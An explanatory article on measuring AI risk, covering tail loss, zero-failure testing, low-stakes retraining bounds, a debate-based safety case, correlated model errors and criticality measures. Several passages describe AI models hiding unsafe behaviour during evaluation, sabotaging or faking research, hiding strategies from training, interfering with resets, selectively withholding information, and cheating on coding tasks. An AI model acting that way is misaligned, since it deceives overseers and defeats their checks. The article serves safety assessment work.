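A steady small loss and a rare disaster can have the same average. Suppose two systems each run 10,000 times. System A loses £100 on every run, while System B loses £1,000,000 on one run and nothing on the rest. Both lose an average of £100 a run.

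*Tail loss*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases. The worst 1% of 10,000 runs is 100 runs. For B, these are the one disaster and 99 runs that lose nothing, so the tail loss is £10,000.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £100 | £100 |
| Average of the worst 10% | £100 | £1,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% | £100 | £10,000 |
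| Average of the worst 0.1% | £100 | £100,000 |
| Worst-case loss | £100 | £1,000,000 |

A company with large reserves might not care which system it uses. A company with £500,000 in the bank should choose system A, because B's single loss would bankrupt it. Tail loss, the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, approaches the worst-case loss as that fraction shrinks. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) states this as a limit.

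A percentile is a poor substitute for the worst-case loss. More than 99% of B's runs lose nothing, so B's 99th-percentile loss is £0, which looks better than A's £100. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) points out that a percentile doesn't measure the losses beyond it.

A common shortcut for calculating tail loss also fails here. It averages all the losses at or above the percentile. B's percentile is £0 and every run loses at least £0, so the shortcut averages all 10,000 runs and gives £100. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses the shortcut only for continuous distributions, which have no such lumps. A formula that works for any distribution, which *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* takes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

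$$T_q = \min_v \left\{ v + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(L - v,\,0)] \right\}$$

Here *q* is the worst fraction, *L* is the loss and *v* is any amount of money. For B, with *q* at 1%, the formula reaches its minimum at *v* = £0, where it gives £100 ÷ 0.01 = £10,000.

Tail loss is also useful when the probabilities are doubtful. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that it equals the highest expected loss possible if every outcome's true probability is at most 1/*q* times the estimate. With *q* at 1%, B's disaster could be up to 100 times as likely as the assessor thought. At that limit, it would happen once in 100 runs, for an expected loss of £10,000.

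However, tail loss can understate very rare disasters. Suppose a dose has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, a loss of £2,000,000, and otherwise causes no loss. Its expected loss is £2, and the average loss over its worst 1% of outcomes is only £200. The tail loss reaches the full £2,000,000 only when it covers the worst one-millionth of outcomes or less, and few hospitals have enough data to measure that.

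According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Its formula for risk multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations. If every loss counts as a violation, that product is £100 for both A and B, so anyone using the formula should report the severity separately.

### Evidence for each class

For an optimisation task, a fairly small sample can show whether a system is good enough. Suppose the cost of the parcel company's routes typically varies by about £800 from day to day. After 100 days, the average is accurate to within about £160, with 95% confidence. That is enough to confirm a saving of £500 a day if the company already knows the average cost of its present plans. This works because no day can cost more than £14,000. A hundred runs of System B would probably show no loss.

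For a safety-critical task, the assessor has to show that unacceptable outcomes are rare, usually without having seen any. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, credited it to Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

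*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials for the first three rates in this table. The same formula gives the others.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 |

A hospital that sets 500 doses a day could run 30,000 trials in two months, but 3 million would take more than 16 years. This kind of testing is far too slow to verify the failure rates of around one in a billion that aviation engineers seek.

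Tests of language models are often much too small to support such claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result rules out only rates of harmful answers above about 1 in 700. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set.

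Requiring zero failures in testing also rejects many systems that are safe enough. A system that fails once in 20,000 trials has half the failure rate allowed by a target of 1 in 10,000, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. With a larger sample, the assessor can allow some failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of software that recognises stop signs. To show with 99.99% confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 500, testers could use 100,000 images and accept up to 148 misses.

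Testing safeguards separately takes far fewer trials, but it requires an extra assumption. Suppose dosing software produces no fatal doses in 30,000 trials, and a pharmacist catches all 300 fatal doses that testers slip into the orders. The software's failure rate is then below about 1 in 10,000, and the pharmacist's is below about 1 in 100. Multiplying these limits gives a combined failure rate below about 1 in a million from 30,300 trials.

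That figure holds only if the pharmacist catches the software's real errors as reliably as the planted ones, and a mistake in the patient's record could mislead both the pharmacist and the software. *R-BED* gives a bound that doesn't assume independence. Two safeguards fail together at most as often as the more reliable one fails, which here is 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying upper bounds can also make the estimate too high, because the pessimism in each bound compounds.

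### When the trials are not representative

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle in use. If testers run 300 patients' records 100 times each, they have 30,000 trials. But if the software always fails for certain kinds of patient and never for others, those trials provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The upper bound on the share of patients at risk is then 1%, not 0.01%.

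*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents a method for cases where the tests may not be independent. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results. The paper applies it to protection systems in nuclear power plants and safety subsystems in self-driving vehicles.

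The cases may also come from the wrong population. The stop-sign test uses pictures from public streets in Germany, so its result is weak evidence of how the software would do in Japan. Likewise, trials on adults don't show that a dosing system is safe for children, however many adults take part.

Developers can undermine a test by using it to improve the system. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have already adjusted to pass. A clean record on questions the developers have seen is much weaker evidence than one on new questions. A major update also weakens the evidence, because the trials tested the old system.

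A capable AI system might behave differently when it recognises a test. Navaie (2026) warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so a pass could be a result of deception. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model could pass them all.

Testers often fix each failure they find, but failures they haven't seen can remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of unsafe failure and update it as testing continues. The developer stops testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the inputs come independently from one unchanging distribution.

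### Minimising cost within a safety limit

Many tasks have both tolerable and intolerable outcomes. The parcel company's £14,000 worst case assumes that the planner can't keep a driver at the wheel for 16 hours. If it could, an exhausted driver might kill someone, and route planning would become safety-critical. But the company would still want cheap routes. It can set a hard constraint, as the hospital did for fatal doses, and minimise the expected loss within it:

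$$\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[L(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(L(\pi) > \ell) \le \delta$$

The policy π is a way of planning routes, ℓ is the acceptable loss, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The company might enforce the limit by banning shifts longer than nine hours. If the cheapest plan costs £9,600 without that rule and £10,000 with it, the rule costs £400 a day.

Computer scheduling has a precise version of this problem. In *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (2020), Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues study a processor that receives *hard* jobs, which must never miss their deadlines, and *soft* jobs, which incur a penalty when they are late. In a small example, one job of each kind arrives every three units of time, and both are due within two units. The hard job takes one unit. The soft job takes one unit 40% of the time and two units otherwise,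 with a penalty of 10 if it is late.

| Schedule | Hard jobs late | Soft jobs late | Average cost per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard job first, then soft job | None | 60% | 2 |
| Hard job only | None | All | 3.33 |
| Soft job first, then hard job | 60% | None | 0 |

The costs in the table cover only soft jobs, so a scheduler that minimised only those costs would choose the last row. With the constraint, the first row is the best choice.

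Another approach is to put a high penalty on late hard jobs and let the scheduler minimise the total. In this example, any penalty above 10 is enough, provided the scheduler finds the best schedule. This approach can fail badly when a program has to learn the schedule. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested deep Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, on eight systems containing hard jobs. With a very high penalty as the only safeguard, the program missed a hard deadline in six of them.

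They then added a *shield*, which removes any action that could lead to a missed hard deadline. This guarantees that the hard jobs finish on time, whatever the program has learnt. Restricting the actions didn't necessarily raise the cost of late soft jobs. With another method, which simulates possible futures before each decision, the average cost was lower with the safety rules than with the penalty in all eight systems. In a system with two hard tasks and five soft ones, it fell from 3.44 to 1.93.

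The guarantee depends on knowing the longest time each hard job can take, and on having enough processor time for all of them. It would fail if a job took longer than the designers thought possible. A limit on drivers' hours would fail in the same way if the software underestimated driving times.

A designer can also limit the tail loss, as in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A £5,000 limit on the average of the worst 1% of losses would rule out System B but not System A, which no limit on their overall average losses could do. The paper describes an earlier training method that adjusts a penalty depending on whether the tail loss is above or below the limit. This method is more flexible than a shield, but the system can exceed the limit while learning, and the tail loss is only an estimate.

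Whichever method the designer uses, scoring cost and safety separately prevents a good result on one from hiding a bad result on the other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores an agent's compliance with rules, such as a ban on destructive operations, separately from its accuracy.

### Two classes or a continuous scale

A sharp boundary separates tasks that are almost equally risky. If the acceptable loss is £1,000,000, a task that could lose £990,000 needs only good average performance, while one that could lose £1,010,000 needs a safety case. The boundary also puts a task that could kill one person in the same class as one that could kill a thousand. A company could split a large task into smaller ones to keep each below the boundary.

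Every system carries some risk, so the National Academies call the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe "a common misconception". They define safety risk by both the frequency and severity of harm, and consider a system safe when that risk is below the tolerable level. They also describe an engineering scale with four safety integrity levels, on which traffic lights might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls would need level 4.

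The argument for keeping two classes is that some choices are all-or-nothing. The company has to decide whether savings on ordinary days can compensate for the worst outcome, and it can't settle that from a score of 6 out of 10. A continuous scale also makes it tempting to approve a dangerous task because its score is only slightly above another task's.

The class and the size of the possible loss are both useful if they are used for different purposes. The class can determine what kind of evidence to demand, such as an average loss or an upper bound on a failure rate, and the size of the possible loss can determine how much. Navaie proposes a similar principle, that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse.

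### Average-case and worst-case standards

Navaie argues that mainstream AI research optimises average performance, whereas safety research has to limit the worst outcomes. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent in most of AI, but the remaining 0.1% might include a catastrophe. Navaie found that only four of ten papers on AI alignment reported worst-case or adversarial results, although this was a small pilot in which one person classified the papers.

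A worst-case standard makes most sense when a person or an AI is looking for the system's weak points. An attacker who finds one prompt that works will use it repeatedly, so the prompt matters even if it is rare in ordinary use. The same is true of a weakness found by an AI agent with the wrong aim, like the one that borrowed money to pay forged invoices.

The standard stops being informative, though, if it is applied to everything. A good delivery plan could put a van on a street just as a child runs out. If that counts as the planner's worst outcome, route planning and drug dosing are both safety-critical, and the standard doesn't help the assessor decide which to check.

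It can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a blood thinner would prevent 1,000 deaths among a million patients but cause 50. A hospital that judged the drug only by its worst possible outcome would withhold it, and 950 more people would die. *R-BED* says a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. If this meant no chance of such harm was acceptable, it would rule out the blood thinner and most surgery.

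The National Academies warn that a single model designed to be robust may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They suggest keeping risk below a tolerable level across a range of plausible conditions, rather than every conceivable one. They also expect better results from systems that combine models or switch between them. In the hospital example, using Model 2 for everyone costs £41.50 more per dose on average than using Model 1. If the hospital can reliably tell adults from children, it can use Model 1 for adults and Model 2 for children. The average loss is then £67, lower than with either model alone, and neither ward is more than £120 worse off than with the best possible model.

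## Checking whether small losses add up to a large one

Losses from the pieces of a task can add up to more than a company can afford, even if each piece stays below its acceptable loss. Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to decide a million refund requests a year. The worst decision on one request costs the shop £100, so each decision has a criticality of £100. If the system made the worst decision every time, the shop would lose £100 million a year.

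The shop could survive losing £20 million. Deciding one refund is an optimisation task, but deciding a year's refunds is safety-critical. Both ratings are correct, so an assessor has to state whether a rating covers one decision or a *deployment*, meaning all the decisions the system makes while it is in use. A manager who saw only the £100 at stake in one refund might leave the system unchecked all year.

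### From one decision to a deployment

Multiplying the worst loss per decision by the number of decisions often overestimates the total by a lot, because people would notice the damage and stop the system. Dosing software that sets 500 doses a day could in theory cause £1 billion of losses daily, but staff would stop using it after the first few deaths. Small losses can go on for much longer. If the refund system underpaid every customer by £2, the shop might not notice for a year, and customers would lose £2 million.

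As with the invoice agent, the useful figure covers only the decisions the system could make before somebody was certain to stop it:

| Period | Decisions | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | £100 |
| One week, if staff review refunds weekly | About 19,000 | £1.9 million |
| One year, with no review | 1,000,000 | £100 million |

With a reliable weekly review, the worst case is well below the shop's limit of £20 million.

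### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which the total harm from many small mistakes would stay small. He called a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long time matters. If the system behaves badly, developers can collect new data and retrain it before it does serious damage.

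The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is a limit on how much one decision can change the expected result, assuming that an *aligned* system, one that does what people want, takes every later decision.
- *k* is the *latency*, or the delay before retraining takes effect. The developer can train the system on everything up to decision *t* before it has to make decision *t* + *k*.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

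The target is a total result that falls short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. The table leaves out the constant and uses the shop's figures, ρ = £100 and *T* = 1,000,000, so the largest possible total loss, ρ*T*, is £100 million.

| Latency *k* | Possible damage before retraining takes effect, ρ*k* | Bound for the whole year, ρ*k*√*T* | Share of largest possible loss |
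|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | £1,000 | £1 million | 1% |
| 100 | £10,000 | £10 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | £100,000 | £100 million | 100% |

At a latency of 1,000, the bound would allow the system to get every decision wrong. The bound is useful only when *k* is well below √*T*. The shop's system makes about 114 decisions an hour, so a latency of 10 is about five minutes and a latency of 1,000 is just under nine hours. Retraining once a day would therefore be too slow for the bound to guarantee anything.

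A longer deployment helps, because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*. At a latency of 1,000, the bound falls to 1% of the largest possible loss only after ten billion decisions, which would take the shop 10,000 years.

An assessor can also easily set ρ too low, because it has to hold in every situation the system could create. Suppose the system can raise its own refund limit from £100 to £50,000. Raising the limit does no harm if an aligned system takes over straight afterwards, but otherwise the next decision could lose £50,000. ρ is therefore £50,000, although an assessor who looked only at ordinary requests would put it at £100.

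Christiano thinks that even in a low-stakes world, where safeguards forced every big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, AI could still go badly wrong if people couldn't understand the steps.

### Why retraining should limit the total

Christiano's argument starts by assuming that the developer can measure perfectly how good each decision is. It then compares the actual system with an aligned one, a decision at a time. Let *L_t* be the expected loss if the actual system takes the first *t* decisions and an aligned system takes the rest. *L*_0 is then the loss with an aligned system throughout, and *L_T* is the loss with the actual system throughout. The gap between them is

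$$L_T - L_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (L_t - L_{t-1})$$

Each term is the extra loss from one decision, which is at most ρ. The total therefore can't exceed ρ*T*, and it will be much lower if retraining makes the later terms small.

The reason to expect this comes from *online learning*, the study of algorithms that make a series of decisions and learn as they go. In this field, an algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. In 1957, Hannan extended Savage's idea of regret to repeated games in this way. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret per round falls to zero or below as the rounds go on.

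The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. If the player always guesses the average of the opponent's past numbers, the total regret is at most 4 + 4 ln *T* after *T* rounds, however the opponent picks the numbers. Over a million rounds that is about 59, although the loss in a single round can be up to 1. The strategy works because one new number can move the average of *t* numbers by at most 1/*t*, so the best guess changes more and more slowly.

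In harder problems, regret often grows with √*T*, as in Christiano's target. Stochastic gradient descent, a standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its loss on recent examples. Its regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than √*T* if the loss is *convex*, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point.

The proof doesn't cover language models because a neural network's loss isn't convex. It can have many separate valleys, and training may settle in a poor one. Christiano accepts this but expects a similar result to hold. He argues that if training can't find the best network, that should hold back the aligned system in the comparison too. He also says any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned system isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one. That is a reasonable hope,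 but an assessor shouldn't report ρ*k*√*T* as a proven limit for a neural network.

For convex losses, slow retraining does less damage than Christiano's formula suggests. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives the best known regret bound as roughly √(*T* + *d*), where *d* is the total delay over all decisions. If every decision has the same latency *k*, the bound becomes about ρ√(*kT*). At a latency of 1,000, the shop's figure is £3.2 million instead of £100 million.

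None of these bounds rules out a few terrible decisions. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the usual goal in online learning implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. A total regret of 1,000 over a million decisions counts as a good result by that standard, whether each unit of regret is a loss of £100 or a death.

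Plaut and colleagues study a system that can ask a human mentor for help. They want its total chance of causing a catastrophe to be almost as low as the mentor's. They prove that, in the worst case, the system must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, both the system's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero as the deployment gets longer.

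### A safety case that tolerates some errors

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's setting to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The paper focuses mainly on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

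The company trains the agent through *debate*, in which one AI system argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
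4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim deals with small losses adding up. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the judges will miss or how much harm those errors would do, so they treat every error as though a highly capable adversary had chosen it. They ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take, a number they call *Z*, and whether the agent could take that many in one run. A run might last 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection. At the end, the agent hands over a research paper, which must pass several further debates, and the developers reset the data centre.

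Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and *Z* is 10. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. But an agent attempting sabotage wouldn't spread its errors at random. If the 0.1% limit held only as an average over ten runs, the agent could behave perfectly in nine and take all ten bad actions in the tenth. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, so retraining must be quick enough to stop a burst of errors.

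The argument also requires the runs to be isolated from each other, or errors could accumulate across them. Isolation could fail if the agent interferes with the reset, or if copies of it make matching choices without communicating because they are the same model. *Z* could fall if continued training makes the agent more capable. The judges must reliably reward correct answers, and the agent must not hide good strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee that the agent won't hide strategies, and they say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

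They also give a version of the bound that allows for an imperfect training signal, ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*, where ε′ is the share of cases that the agent still gets wrong after debate training. With ρ at £100, a latency of 10 and ε′ at 1%, the shop's figures would be:

| Decisions | ρ*k*√*T* | ρε′*T* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| 100 million | £10 million | £100 million |

The loss from slow learning falls from £1 to 10p per decision, but the loss from the remaining mistakes stays at £1 per decision however long the system runs.

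Harm can accumulate even if every answer is correct. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an AI that gives sound advice about experiments but systematically avoids mentioning what the researchers have overlooked. Each answer passes its check, but together the answers serve the AI's own aim. The proposal is to train the AI with a game that rewards it for varying its answers in ways that would disrupt such a plan. The game is meant to make at least half of the AI's outputs good, provided that every bad output has a good alternative that scores about as well. If a plan needed 20 bad outputs in a row, and each output independently had a one-in-two chance of being good, the plan would succeed about once in a million attempts. One critic objects that the game might push an honest AI towards bad outputs half the time.

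### Errors that nobody can check

Retraining corrects only the errors that a person or an automatic check can recognise. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. It assumes that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Even so, much of the work has no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. When those mistakes are biased in the same direction, doing more research doesn't average them out.

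In one of their examples, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. The papers look convincing together, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten papers are wrong once in ten billion cases, but if the papers can only be wrong because the theory is false, all ten are wrong once in ten cases.

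The agents may also share training data and *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), and the human reviewers may share biases. These links can be hard to find, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them appear connected. In other sciences, later experiments often expose such mistakes, but a company that trusted the ten papers might release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

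Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more of them in AI research, but don't measure how many more. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. The result shows that current models can produce misleading work on hard tasks. It is weak evidence about errors that nobody catches, because the testers caught the cheating.

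### Independent errors and shared errors

The refund system shows how much this matters. Suppose each of its million decisions has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £100. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that every copy of the model shares a fault that makes every decision wrong and goes unnoticed for a year.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £100,000 | £100,000 |
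| Typical year | £94,000 to £106,000 | £0 |
| Chance of losing more than £20 million | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if the fault is present | Not applicable | £100 million |

The averages are equal, as they were for Systems A and B, but only the shared fault threatens the shop's survival.

Even a weak link between errors has a large effect. If *n* errors each have a correlation of *r* with every other, their average is only as steady as the average of this many independent errors:

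$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the losses from any two decisions have a correlation of 0.01, the average loss over a million decisions varies as much as the average over about 100 independent ones. The shop's expected loss stays at £100,000, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the loss varies from year to year, rises from about £3,000 to £316,000.

The same formula shows that copies of a model can do little to correct each other's errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that require rough numerical estimates. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median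 of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the answers were 93% less spread out, but the shared error was almost unchanged. No judge decided who was right, so this wasn't a test of the debate method in the safety case. The models were also fairly small, so larger ones might behave differently.

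Using different models gives limited protection because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common. When a model graded other models' answers, it also marked mistakes as correct if it would have made them itself.

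In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

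A second model that checks every refund therefore has the same weakness as a second pharmacist who relies on the same patient record. Suppose the first model gets 1% of a million refunds wrong. If the second model's errors were independent and it missed 1% of those mistakes, 100 would get through and cost up to £10,000. If it missed half of them because it had the same blind spots as the first, 5,000 would get through and cost up to £500,000.

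## Finding the critical decisions within a task

A pharmacist who can't check every step of a dosing program's work needs to know which steps matter most. C doesn't show this because it is one number for the whole task. Researchers have applied the same subtraction to single decisions, mostly in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent often estimates an *action value*, Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting well afterwards.

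### The highest action value minus the lowest

The *decision criticality* of a situation is

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In terms of losses, this is the worst expected loss minus the best. Suppose a program makes these decisions for one patient (the figures are invented):

| Decision | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss | Decision criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the first dose | £0 | £50 | £50 |
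| Tablet or drip | £0 | £300 | £300 |
| Size of the dose | £0 | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |

Nearly all of the task's criticality comes from the size of the dose, so a pharmacist with time for one check should check that.

Decision criticality can also be far smaller than C, because the calculation assumes every later decision is good. With a £10,000 cap on each payment, no single decision by the invoice agent has a criticality above £10,000, although the agent could still lose £8 million in total. Christiano's ρ is an upper limit on the same quantity, so it also misses losses that add up over many decisions.

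### Giving advice at the right moments

An early use of the measure was to decide when to give advice. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had an agent that had mastered a game teach another agent, but let it give advice only a fixed number of times. The teacher could use its advice at the start or save it for situations where the decision criticality was above a threshold. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Torrey and Taylor credit the measure to Clouse, who had used it to estimate how confident a learner was.

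A teacher can still waste advice on a student who was about to make the right move. Torrey and Taylor therefore also tried methods in which either the student announced its move first or the teacher predicted it. In a task with three possible moves, the teacher predicted correctly only about half the time at best.

The pharmacist has the same problem, because decision criticality measures how bad a mistake could be but not how likely it is. If the program sets a fatal dose once in ten million cases, checking the dose saves an average of 20p per case. If it wrongly chooses between a tablet and a drip once in 100 cases, at a cost of £300 each time, checking that choice saves an average of £3 per case.

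The measure also assumes the worst about whoever makes the decision. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) calls it pessimistic for this reason. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The situation has a high criticality, even though it looks uncritical, because the driver could suddenly turn the wheel and hit a wall. The paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions. That works for an experienced driver but is risky for a new AI system, because nobody may know which of its actions are plausible.

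### Random actions and safety margins

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the worst action with random ones. Their *true criticality* is the expected drop in reward if the agent takes *n* random actions in a row and then goes back to its policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{policy}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid n \text{ random actions, then policy}]$$

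In the video game Pong, for example, a random move can lose a point when the ball is close to the paddle, but it does little harm when the ball is far away, because the player has time to recover. Measuring the effect of several actions in a row also accounts for some of the harm from a run of mistakes.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, the same team's longer paper from 2024, describes the method in full. The researchers let an agent play from a given moment and recorded its reward. They then returned to that moment, made the agent take *n* random actions and recorded the new reward. They repeated this at least ten times, until the average drop in reward was accurate to within about 0.2 points. Collecting the data for two games and two kinds of agent took about a week of computing, so the method is too slow to use while an agent is working.

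They used a *proxy* for that, a rough measure that takes almost no time to compute. The proxy was the highest action value minus the lowest for one kind of agent, and the highest log action probability minus the lowest for the other. It often differed from the true criticality, so they measured both at moments from 1,000 games for each agent and worked out how large the true criticality was likely to be at each level of the proxy.

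The result is a *safety margin*, the largest number of random actions the agent could take with a 95% chance that the expected drop in reward stays within a limit set by the user. A margin of zero means that even one random action might push the drop past that limit. On held-out data, the 95% bounds held in 93% to 100% of cases.

### The Beamrider result

The researchers then checked whether the margins shrank before an agent failed. In the Atari game Beamrider, the player's ship shoots at enemy ships and can be destroyed. Over 100 games, they compared the average margin with the margin one step before the ship's destruction, allowing a drop of one point. They also counted how many of the losses occurred when the margin was in the lowest 5%.

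| Agent's training method | Average margin | Margin one step before destruction | Losses within the lowest 5% of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 9.2 | 2.5 | 47% |
| APE-X | 4.7 | 2.0 | 22% |

If the margins were unrelated to the losses, about 5% of the losses would fall in that group. The 2024 paper infers from the A3C result that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of an agent's losses. But nobody intervened during the experiment, so it doesn't show how many ships a supervisor would have saved. The percentages also describe the last step before destruction, which may be too late to act. Even for the better agent, more than half of the losses happened outside the lowest 5%.

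*Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality*, another 2024 paper by the same researchers, applies the margins to a different kind of agent. It repeats the 47% figure and adds examples from Beamrider but no new count of losses, so it isn't an independent test. The researchers listed a study with human supervisors and a comparison between simulation and the real world as future work. Until someone does such studies with language-model agents, a result from an Atari game is weak evidence about them.

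The method also needs a simulator, because a hospital can't give patients random doses to see what happens.

### What this means for worst minus best

Grushin and colleagues used random actions because the best policy may be intractable to find and the agent may be wrong about which action is worst.

Comparing a random action with the agent's own choice avoids these problems, but it fails when that choice is terrible. In the earlier painkiller example, the patient's pain is valued at a loss of £200 at 5 mg and £50 at 10 mg, and 20 mg kills the patient. One program takes all this into account, while another counts only pain and so picks 20 mg.

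| | Program that knows the true losses | Program that counts only pain |
|---|---|---|
| Dose it picks | 10 mg | 20 mg |
| Worst loss minus best loss | £1,999,950 | £1,999,950 |
| Average loss of a random dose minus loss of its own dose | £666,700 | −£1,333,250 |
| Worst minus best by its own figures | £1,999,950 | £200 |

For the second program, a random dose would be an improvement, so the true criticality is negative just when the patient is about to die. The 2024 paper acknowledges this weakness. The margins still shrank before the Beamrider agents lost their ships, which the researchers attribute to the agents having learnt from similar situations where the choice of action did matter. That wouldn't help the second program, because its own figures never include a death.

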